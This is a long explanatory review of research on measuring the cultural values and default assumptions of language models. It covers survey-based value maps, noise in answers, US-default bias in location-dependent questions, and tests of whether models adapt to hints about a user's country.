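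The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes too far. For example, about 31 per cent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8 per cent of the time by default and 73.9 per cent of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

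*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) asked nine open models the same questions before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between possible answers. Every model's answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and closer to Americans' afterwards. Part of this change may not reflect opinion, because models tuned on human feedback also tend to spread their probability less evenly over the options, as Durmus and colleagues note.

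*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) places five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which scores countries on self-expression and secular values. The map uses ten survey questions on matters such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. Principal component analysis reduces each respondent's ten answers to two scores, and averaging these by country gives the positions of 107 countries and territories. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer the same questions as "an average human being", converted the answers to scores in the same way, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country.

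GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Telling it to answer as someone born and living in the country concerned reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan to 0.36. But the instruction increased its distance from Finland to 2.43, and did not reduce the distance for 29 per cent of countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models handled large contrasts, such as those between English-speaking and Arabic-speaking countries, better than small ones among Britain, Canada and the United States.

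The map's two scores account for only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so two populations, or a model and a population, can have the same position on the map and still answer many of the ten questions differently.

### Three assumptions behind the method

A statement such as "this model has Finnish values" assumes that the model would give much the same answers if the question looked slightly different (stability) and that agreement on a few issues extends to others (extrapolability). Trying to correct the model by naming another country assumes that it can take on that country's views (steerability). *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives these assumptions their names and tests them on five leading models of 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

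One study tested whether models' answers were stable by reversing the order of the answer scale in 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, or by asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. The study also had models choose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six value dimensions. So did casting the model as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

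To test extrapolation, researchers had models answer a 24-question survey as residents of 65 countries. The survey scores each country on six dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The researchers grouped the countries by all six scores, then by every smaller set of scores, and checked how well the groupings agreed. With only a few scores, agreement was close to chance. The same was true of the real survey results, so the finding applies as much to Hofstede's scheme as to models. It still gives good reason not to infer a general cultural leaning from one or two issues.

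To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating its people.

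These ratios probably overstate the failure. GlobalOpinionQA contains the share of each population that chose each answer, not individual replies, so the human side of the comparison is presumably based on averages. If opinion in one country is split evenly between 0 and 1, and the average in another is 0.6, the two averages are 0.1 apart, but every person in the first country is 0.5 from its average. By this measure, every one of them would appear to represent their own country poorly. A fairer test would compare the model's distance from a country's average with that of a randomly chosen resident.

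Khan and colleagues also show that a single design choice can create a finding. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that the model valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

### How much of an answer is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models and the 88 countries that had complete data. Their aim was to separate differences between models from accidents of measurement. For each model and question, they calculated

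noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Each σ is the standard deviation of answers to a single question. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. σ_prompt is the spread over 30 versions of the instructions, written in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. σ_culture is the spread of the models' average answers.

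One question is how justifiable abortion is, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, σ_seed was 1.48 and σ_prompt was 1.37, while σ_culture was 1.46. The ratio is therefore (1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46 = 1.95, which means the noise in Yi-6B's answers is almost twice the typical difference between models. The ratio could be calculated for 117 pairs of model and question. It exceeded 1 for 49 of them, and the median was 0.87.

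The formula is stricter than it needs to be. Independent sources of noise are normally combined by adding their squares and taking the square root of the sum. This would give Yi-6B 1.38 instead of 1.95, and some pairs just above 1 would fall below it. The ratio also describes a single run, whereas averaging over many wordings reduces the noise. Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same very liberal answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though the models would clearly differ from Jordan.

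Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units. The table gives the positions of some of the models with neutral instructions.

| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
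| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, including the four from China. This general lean towards positions typical of rich Western countries has held up, and it also appears with other questions and measures, as in GlobalOpinionQA. Claims about a model's exact position or which country it most resembles have not held up. On the traditional–secular axis, some models lean traditional and others secular.

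Consistent answers do not show what a model's position means. GPT-4o mini was among the steadiest models in the study, with a median ratio of 0, yet it landed about three units from GPT-4o, from the same company. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their ratio measures only whether an answer is repeatable, and that repeatability is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity. They asked all the questions in English, so the lean could be weaker in other languages.

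Two models could not be placed because Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Countries differ most on these questions, so leaving them out changes what the test measures. Newer models also refuse some questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8 per cent of the time. Replacing a refusal with the middle of the scale would record an opinion the model never gave, so evaluators should report refusals for each question.

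An evaluator who still wants to place the model on the map should choose the wordings, tones and option orders before seeing any results, test the model with all of them, and publish the range of positions alongside the average. If the range includes both Finland and Uruguay, the report should not name either as the model's nearest country.

### Whether a model should match a national average

Studies of this kind usually treat a smaller distance as better. The strongest reason is the effect a model may have on people who write with its help. Tao and colleagues warn that a model with self-expressive values may lead users to convey more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than they feel. If the same few models do this everywhere, they could gradually make people's opinions more alike. Matching the population is also the right goal when a model is used to simulate survey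 respondents, as in the 59-country study by Jian and colleagues.

A country's average answer is a poor target for an assistant because few people hold that view. If half a country answers 1 on abortion (never justifiable) and half answers 10 (always justifiable), a model that answers 5.5 matches the average but agrees with nobody. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing distributions of answers, as GlobalOpinionQA does. Matching the distribution works for a simulation, but an assistant that did so would have to tell users at random that abortion is always justifiable or that it never is.

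Wightman and colleagues measured how closely each model agreed with each of 50,116 individuals. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. People with more education and income agreed more, and of all the social groups in the study, Muslims agreed least. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation between individuals, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this only to between 28 and 43 per cent, so a model could match Sweden's average and still disagree with many Swedes.

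Their scores also show that a model can do well by choosing middle answers, which are never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 0.745 out of 1, and was one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale.

A more serious objection is that some majority views are harmful. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91 per cent of New Zealanders but only 23 per cent of Tajikistanis said that a man beating his wife is never justified. GPT-3.5 also answered "never", which put it far from Tajikistan, and few people would want to close that gap. The paper also argues that less Western models endorse more human rights violations, but its data support this only weakly. BLOOM, the least Western of the five older models tested, did have the highest rate, at 15.6 per cent of answers. But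 the rate for Qwen, the next least Western, was 14.0 per cent, almost the same as the 13.9 per cent for GPT-3.5, the most Western.

Survey results may not be comparable across all countries. Wightman and colleagues cite research which found that value scores from the World Values Survey are not consistent enough to compare countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Studies report the largest distances between models' answers and survey responses for these same countries. Some survey questions also make little sense for a model, such as those about national pride, because a model has no nationality.

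Durmus and colleagues measure whose opinions a model's answers resemble without claiming that any level of resemblance is ideal, which is the most defensible position. A large distance is then a reason to look more closely at the questions behind it. A developer might decide that the model should present several views on respect for authority, but should leave the distance as it is on questions about wife-beating.

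### Asking for the moral of a story

Survey questions ask about values directly, though values don't usually come up that way in conversation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) instead examines the advice that models give on everyday dilemmas. In the EMNLP conference study *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) ask for the moral of a story. For example, one reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper learns that hard work pays off, while another learns that those with plenty should share.

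Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each of the 196 resulting texts and each wrote a moral, for 588 in total. The models wrote morals for the same texts, prompted to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned. Software then scored how similar any two morals were in meaning.

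The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash drew from stories were closer to individual readers' morals than the morals of readers in the same language were to one another. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even those by people from their own region and language, so asking users which answer they like would not have revealed this lack of variation.

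It is unclear how much of the lost variety is cultural. Answers from two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the human variety was therefore between individuals. Wu and Piper analysed the values in 392 morals from the two strongest models, which works out at one moral per model for each text. That is too few to show whether a model varies less between cultures in particular or simply repeats itself. Asking each model for several morals per text, and recruiting more than three readers, would distinguish between these explanations.

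Stories avoid some of the problems of questionnaires because they have no answer scale to reverse, no middle option to choose, and little that would lead a model to refuse. But the grading depends on software that scores similarity of meaning, and Wu and Piper did not check its scores against human judgments of these morals. They also discarded about 12 per cent of the human morals because they resembled AI output, though restoring them did not change the direction of the results.

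## Testing what a model assumes when no culture is named

Most of the tests described so far name a country or tell the model to answer as someone who lives there. Users seldom do either, because they leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone in Jakarta will ask for "the legal drinking age", without adding "in Indonesia". A model that knows Indonesia's rule may still give this user another country's.

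The language of a question narrows down which culture is meant, but it rarely identifies just one. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. When nothing else in the prompt points to a place, a model is likely to give the answer that most often followed similar questions in its training text, which covers some places more than others. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American with British English and finds that American English has an advantage in the training data, in how models split text into tokens, and in the text they produce.

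### Leaving the country out of the question

Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test set called LocQA from 44 questions whose answers depend on location, such as what shape a stop sign is or whether drivers may turn right on a red light. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded 2,156 answers across 49 locales. They had to keep the translations ambiguous about the locale, so in Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

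The researchers put the bare questions to 32 models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick out the answers in each reply. People agreed with 92 per cent of a sample of 80 of its judgments. The US bias is then

B_US = P_obs − P_exp.

For a given language, P_obs is the share of questions where the model's reply includes the American answer. P_exp is the share of reference answers for that language's locales that match the American answer. The final figure is the average over the 11 non-English languages.

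A question about the legal drinking age shows why the second term is necessary. The table shows the result for a model that answers "21". The result is based on assumed drinking ages of 21 in Indonesia and Malaysia, 20 in Japan, and something other than 21 in every Spanish-speaking locale except the United States.

| Language of the question | Locales where 21 is right | P_obs | P_exp | Difference |
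|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Japanese | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish | 1 of 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The reply is correct in Indonesian, but without the subtraction it would count as American bias. Such coincidences are common on questions about law. Models gave the American answer to these questions 58.9 per cent of the time, but that answer was right for 53.8 per cent of the locales, leaving a bias of only 0.05. On questions about the state and public life, the figures were 40.6 and 10.3 per cent, a bias of 0.30.

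Across all questions, models gave the American answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 26 per cent, so the mean bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers that were not coincidences into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: adds the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, lists Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
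| Selection: prefers a valid answer that matches the American one | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, replies "911" | 8.7% |
| Erasure: replaces the local answer | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives the date of the American one | 6.5% |
| Framing: explains the local answer by contrast with America | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, adds a comparison with English | 1.4% |

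The most common kind of failure does the least harm. A Korean who sees three phone codes labelled by country can pick the right one, but a French speaker who gets only the date of the American constitution has no answer. Evaluators should therefore report this second kind of failure, erasure, separately from the total.

The measure also penalises thorough replies. A model that listed the drinking age in all 20 Spanish-speaking locales would have to include 21, because the United States is one of them. It would score 0.95 on that question, the same as a model that replied only "21". Vague replies have an advantage, because the score falls when the grader finds no answer it can match. This happened in 18.2 per cent of replies overall and in 5 to 51 per cent depending on the model, although excluding these replies did not change the ranking of the models much.

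The grader checked only for the American answer and the answers of the language's own locales, so the results cannot show whether models add American answers more often than Japanese or British ones. In the Korean reply above, for example, it would record the codes for Korea and the United States but not Japan's. Checking for answers from two or three other foreign countries as well would allow that comparison.

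These weaknesses affect the finding that instruction-tuned models lean more towards American answers than base models do. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of about a dozen open models, first showing each three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2, to set the answer format. US bias rose with tuning in every model family. The tuned versions also gave more valid answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). The researchers suggest that tuning teaches models to offer a variety of answers and that models keep giving America as the extra example. But a longer list is more likely to contain any given country's answer, so some of the increase in US bias comes simply from giving more answers, though the study does not show how much.

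### Countries that share a language

For countries with the same language, LocQA has a second measure, the regional bias of a locale c:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c).

P_obs(c) is the number of the model's replies that contain an answer valid for c, divided by the total of these counts for all the language's locales. P_exp(c) is the share c would have if the model favoured no locale. Suppose Brazil and Portugal had different answers to every question, and a model's replies matched Brazil's 30 times and Portugal's 10 times. Brazil's observed share would be 0.75 and its expected share 0.50, so its regional bias would be 1.5, and Portugal's would be 0.5. A score above 1 means a locale appears more often than expected.

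France scored above 1, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo scored below it. In English, the United States was over-represented at the expense of South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. Locales with more speakers generally scored higher, but only by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers. Population, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 41 per cent of the variation. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, was under-represented despite having tens of millions of French speakers. Wealth, or the amount of text each country publishes online, could plausibly account for some of the rest of the variation.

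Instruction tuning tended to reduce regional bias, again probably because tuned models list more answers. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer for a user in Haiti, but it also includes several wrong ones.

### Asking with and without the country

LocQA's results could reflect ignorance as well as a wrong assumption. To separate the two, an evaluator can ask each question again with the country named. Veselovsky and colleagues calculate their explicit–implicit localization gap in this way:

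gap = P(local answer | country named, question in English) − P(local answer | question in the local language).

For Turkey, the explicit version is "I live in Turkey. Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?" and the implicit version is the same question in Turkish without the first sentence. The model chooses between a local answer (rakı) and an American one (whiskey), with the options presented in both orders. The study tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali.

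The largest gap was 68 percentage points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though Aya was designed to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for the 27B version, and from 37 for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for the 70B version. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, the model the researchers examined most closely, chose the local answer. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

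| Type of question | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Which city the user probably lives in | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| Which first name the user probably has | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| Questions adapted from CulturalBench | 75.2 | 86.0 |

The city questions have the largest gap and are the least informative. Once the user has mentioned living in Turkey, choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes almost no cultural knowledge. If the user hasn't mentioned a country, the model can only guess where they live, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of such questions. Declining is reasonable in that case, so evaluators should count it separately from an American answer. The 11-point gap on CulturalBench is probably a better guide to ordinary questions.

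The formula also compares prompts that differ in both their language and whether they name the country. If a model reads Bengali poorly, its gap will grow even if it makes no wrong assumption about the user's country. The retailer in West Bengal can avoid this by asking all 200 questions in Bengali twice, once with the name of the state and once without it.

A model that does badly when no country is named isn't necessarily assuming the United States. When the questions were in English and named no country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer about 60 per cent of the time. Naming the United States raised this to about 90 per cent. Naming a country seems to focus the model's answers even when that country is the supposed default.

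Models still make some errors when a question names the country. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added the locale to LocQA's questions, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

Naming the user's country can also make longer writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models respond 30 times to each of 24 prompts, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite, with and without the country named. Software scored how similar the texts were in meaning. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.298 to 0.323 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o the rise, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the margin of error. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since 30 stories set in Turkey have more in common than 30 stories that could be set anywhere.

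The texts also became more stereotypical when the prompt named the country. This finding is tentative because it relies on GPT-4o's comparisons of pairs of texts, which nobody from the countries concerned checked. The researchers also tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations and leaves the prompt unchanged. For Turkey, steering raised Gemma's share of local answers from 56 to 70 per cent, compared with 91 per cent when the prompt named the country. The steered texts were more varied than those from prompts that named the country, and GPT-4o rated them less stereotypical.

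### Choosing between four valid answers

A model can also show a cultural default on questions where no answer is wrong. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) took 304 questions from BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday knowledge, and removed the country names. Each question has four options, each from a different place among 12 countries and regions. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The model isn't told where each option comes from. Six models answered the questions at four levels of context.

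| Level | What the prompt adds to the question |
|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing |
| C1 | The user's location, such as West Java |
| C2 | The location, and a statement that the user wants a familiar, locally appropriate choice |
| C3 | One fact about each option, such as that toast is a staple in the UK, but no location |

At C0, Arora and colleagues divide the number of times models chose a culture's option by the number of times it appeared, then rescale the 12 results so that they add up to 1. An even spread would give each culture 8.3 per cent. The United Kingdom got 18.2 per cent and the United States 17.0, about 35 per cent between them, while Ethiopia and northern Nigeria got 3.0 per cent each. They also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which was lowest for Gemma 3n and highest for DeepSeek V3.2.

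All the questions were in English, which makes the British and American lead less surprising. Someone who asks about breakfast in English is more likely to be in Britain than in West Java. Toast and eggs are also ordinary breakfasts in many countries, so choosing them does not always mean that a model defaulted to British or American culture. The low figure for northern Nigeria is harder to excuse, because English is Nigeria's official language.

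Option order matters here too. At C0, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose A or B 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased model. Arora and colleagues ran every question four times, moving each option through all four letters, so that this preference helped every culture equally. At C3 they also rotated the order of the facts separately. Models chose the option whose fact came first 28 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Without the extra rotation, models would have seemed to favour whichever culture's fact came first.

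Naming the location made models more likely to choose the option from the user's region. They chose it 43 to 57 per cent of the time at C1 and 50 to 66 per cent at C2. The facts at C3 hardly changed the choices, which Arora and colleagues take as evidence of a deeply entrenched preference. But those facts do not reveal where the user is, so a model has no particular reason to change its choice.

They claim that prompting makes the inequality worse. They compare four well-resourced cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and China) with three poorly resourced ones (Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and Assam). The gap between the two groups' averages grew from C0 to C2 for every model. For DeepSeek V3.2, it grew from 0.122 to 0.176.

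However, the two gaps appear to be on different scales. The C0 figures are shares that add up to 1 over 12 cultures, so the average share is 0.083. The C2 figures make sense only as the rate at which models chose the user's local option, which averages about 0.60. Each question has four options, so the average rate at C0 is about 0.25, three times the average share. Multiplying the C0 gaps by three puts both on roughly the same scale. The average gap over the six models then falls from about 0.33 at C0 to 0.17 at C2, so prompting seems to have roughly halved the inequality instead of widening it.

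A serious problem remains even at C2, where models chose the northern Nigerian option for users in northern Nigeria only 41 per cent of the time.

### The apparent preference for Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, April 2026) tests eight models on 1,320 open questions about culture, which the researchers wrote and then translated into 23 more languages. A typical prompt asks what values shape family life in a "region/place", then tells the model to be brief and choose the place itself. In July 2026, news reports on the study said that all the main language models favored Japan. Taiwan's TechNews presented this as overturning the belief that models reflect Western and especially American values (*研究揭密：主流模型為什麼獨鍾日本文化*, 2026).

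Depending on the model, 43 to 78 per cent of references were to countries where the language of the prompt is official. Japan's lead appears only among the remaining references, where it came first for five models. The United States came first for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether models mention Japan or the United States more often also depends on the language. Of the 24 languages, 22 are not the main language of either country. Models mentioned Japan more often in 11 of these, including Chinese, Russian and French, and the United States more often in the other 11, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili. The most striking result was in English, where models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 replies.

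Because the prompt tells the model to pick a place, the study measures which country the model chooses as an example, not what it assumes about a user who asks about a local rule. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) asked both people and models to pick a successful country and write about it. An Asian country was the choice of 47 per cent of people and of 57 to 100 per cent of replies, depending on the model. The models' choices were narrower than people's, but people also often chose Asian countries.

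The finding is therefore compatible with an American default on other topics. For example, a model could draw its examples of tea ceremonies from Japan and still give the American emergency number. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a questionnaire about values without naming a culture, and most of the models came closest to the United States.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base and tuned models, but only in English. Tuned models generally mentioned more countries in total but concentrated more heavily on Japan and the United States. In the OLMo family, whose intermediate versions are public, most of this shift came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written example replies. The number of valid answers a model lists does not affect this comparison the way it affects LocQA's, so the result is separate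 evidence that tuning narrows a model's defaults.

### What the right default is

All these tests show what a model does by default, but an evaluator also has to decide which behaviour counts as good. A model could answer for the most likely place, list several answers, or ask where the user is.

Answering for the most likely place is quick and usually right, but the same people always get the wrong answers. Suppose 60 per cent of those who ask in some language live in country A, 30 per cent in B and 10 per cent in C, and the three countries have different rules. A model that always answers for A is right 60 per cent of the time, the most any single answer can achieve, but wrong for every user in B and C. A model that chose a country at random in proportion to its users would spread the errors more widely but be right only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

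Language is also a poor guide to where immigrants, foreign students and other people living abroad are. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) put 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination to seven American and Chinese models, in English and Chinese. One annotator labelled all 2,520 replies by the country whose rules they described. With no further instruction, about 24 per cent of the English replies described American rules alone, and most of the others compared countries or stayed general. About 51 per cent of the Chinese replies described China's rules, which could be useless to a Chinese speaker who lives in Germany, even if the reply sounded fluent and confident.

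When the researchers told models to give a single answer, American rules rose to 74.5 per cent of the English replies, while China's rules rose only slightly, to 53.3 per cent of the Chinese ones. Forcing a choice is useful for revealing a hidden preference, but it can greatly exaggerate how often users would ordinarily meet the American default in English.

Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location when the rules depend on it and the user hasn't given it, or state at the start which country the answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and may burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. Long comparisons of many countries are hard to read. They have not tested these remedies on users, so how much inconvenience to accept for accuracy remains a matter of judgment.

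The best response depends on the question. If the answer is the same everywhere the language is spoken, the model does not need to ask where the user is. If the answer is short and has only a few variants, as with emergency numbers, the model should list them by country, since a person in danger should not have to answer a question first. Advice on tax or dismissal from a job is too long to repeat for 20 countries, so asking is better. In most low-stakes cases, the model can answer for the most likely country if it names that country, because users elsewhere can then see that the answer does not apply and correct the model. Separate tests should measure how well models use such corrections and subtler hints.

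A test of defaults should record these behaviours instead of marking replies right or wrong. The retailer could sort the replies to its questions that name no culture into five groups: right for West Bengal, right only for another place such as Bangladesh, several labelled answers, a request for the user's location, and no usable answer. Before seeing the results, it should decide which groups are acceptable. If all its customers live in West Bengal, it can put the state's name in the assistant's standing instructions and run the 200 questions again to check whether the answers change.

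## Testing whether a model adapts to hints about the user

Many users don't state their country but hint at it by mentioning a shop, giving a postcode or complaining about a public holiday. A good assistant would use these hints. To test whether a model does, an evaluator keeps the question fixed, varies what the conversation reveals about the user, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The DiSCo study used the simplest version, telling models the user's location, which made them choose the local option more often. Hints are harder because a model has to work out what they imply before it can adapt its answer.

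The evaluator also has to know how the response should change. That is easy for units of measurement but not for norms, because two people from the same country can live differently.

### Six levels of hint

The thermometer conversation that Miao and colleagues used comes from a dataset called CAPRI. Its main part has 3,672 conversations. Each ends with a question about a picture, and the answer is a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The researchers wrote each conversation once with gaps, then filled them with details from up to ten countries. For example, an American user mentions *The New York Times* and the date 08/15/1952 before asking how fast a tractor goes, while a French user mentions *Le Monde* and 15/09/1952. Everything else, including the question, stays the same. Each conversation has six versions.

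| Level | What the model sees besides the picture |
|---|---|
| Question only | No conversation before the question |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with neutral wording such as "an online platform" in place of the hints |
| One hint | The conversation up to the first hint, then the question |
| Two hints | The conversation up to the second hint, then the question |
| Full | The whole conversation, with both hints |
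| Country stated | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

The neutral version is a control, because a conversation can change an answer for reasons unrelated to culture. Miao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked about words with no settled meaning, for example by asking whether a clock shows "evening" or "night". After a first hint, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the same switch, from "evening" to "night", for nine of the ten countries, so the change was not adaptation.

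At each level, models named the user's country in one task and answered the question in a separate one, where the right unit earned credit even if the number was wrong. Without hints, they almost never named the right country, and they used the right unit 30 to 60 per cent of the time. With one hint, they named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two they almost always did, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

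The prompt for the second task told models to tailor the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". Ordinary users don't give this reminder, so the gap could be larger in everyday use.

An average over all the conversations can also hide a failure to adapt. When there were no hints, models leaned towards metric units but gave prices in US dollars. By CAPRI's answer key, a model that did this every time and ignored all hints would be right in 2,730 of the 3,672 conversations, or 74 per cent. The models' starting scores were lower, so they did not always answer this way, but a score of 74 per cent would not show that a model adapts. The matched conversations can be used to avoid this problem by giving a model credit only when it answers correctly for both the French and the American user in the same conversation. A model that ignores hints would then score zero.

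Some hints also reveal too much. For example, if the user mentions that it feels like 25 °C in a conversation about the distance between two cats, a model can continue in metric units without inferring where the user is.

People don't score 100 per cent either. Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in the countries concerned to play the chatbot. These participants chose the right unit in 91.2 per cent of 737 conversations, but in only 75.0 per cent of a further 124 conversations with an American user, which were included to check that they were paying attention to the hints.

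### What step-by-step prompting changes

Miao and colleagues compared guided reasoning, in which their prompt told models to work out the user's background first, with ordinary reasoning, in which models got no advice on what to think about. Ordinary reasoning alone improved the choice of units. With guidance, the best model in each family was at least as accurate on units as on countries.

Small models benefited less from guided prompting. The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for an explicit link between the user's background and the unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". Under guided prompting, this link appeared in 97 per cent of the traces from Qwen's 32B model and 71 per cent of those from its 8B model. In the Gemma family, the share ranged from 3 per cent for the smallest model to 93 per cent for the largest. These figures are probably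 too low, because the search matched only fixed phrases and missed links that were worded differently.

Guided prompting tells the model that the user's culture matters, but half the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model recognizes this on its own. Results with guidance show what a model can do, but users get something closer to the results without it. A developer can put the guidance in a product's standing instructions, but a model that looks for a cultural background in every conversation may also use it where it is irrelevant. CAPRI cannot detect this problem because the user's country matters to all of its unit questions.

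All the main conversations are in English. In a small trial with 63 conversations about prices, the researchers translated the Korean, French and Brazilian versions into the local language. Qwen's 32B model then identified the country easily, even without hints, and the gap shrank. It still gave 29 per cent of prices in dollars when given only the question, compared with 5 per cent when given the full conversation.

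### Users who follow some norms and reject others

Knowing a user's country is nearly enough to choose the right units, but not to tell which cultural norms the user follows. Someone from an Afghan family, for example, may or may not keep a halal diet. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this variation. Its first version, CCBench-Health, has 60 invented users, or personas, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The model being tested reads a persona's 18 earlier conversations with an assistant and then answers a health question from a real online forum. Pairing each persona with each of the 52 questions gives 3,120 combinations.

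The norms come from Mosaica, a collection of cultural profiles that experts compiled from interviews. Each norm depends on one or more values. For every persona, the researchers set each value at random to +1 (the persona holds it) or −1 (the persona does not). They then average the values behind each norm:

μ(norm) = (sum of the scores of its values) / (number of its values).

The persona follows the norm if μ is positive and avoids it if μ is negative. If μ is zero, the persona is neutral and the norm does not count towards the score.

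Suppose an Afghan persona values religious adherence but not family duty. Keeping a halal diet depends only on religious adherence, so μ = 1 and the persona follows it. Judging one's health by the ability to perform family duties depends only on family duty, so μ = −1 and the persona avoids it. Letting a husband or father make medical decisions depends on both values, so μ = (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the persona is neutral.

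The rule is an easy way to produce variety within each culture, but the resulting combinations of values may not resemble those of real people, whose values tend to be correlated. It also relies on the assumption that people who reject a value reject the habits attached to it, but many people keep their family's diet long after they have given up its religion.

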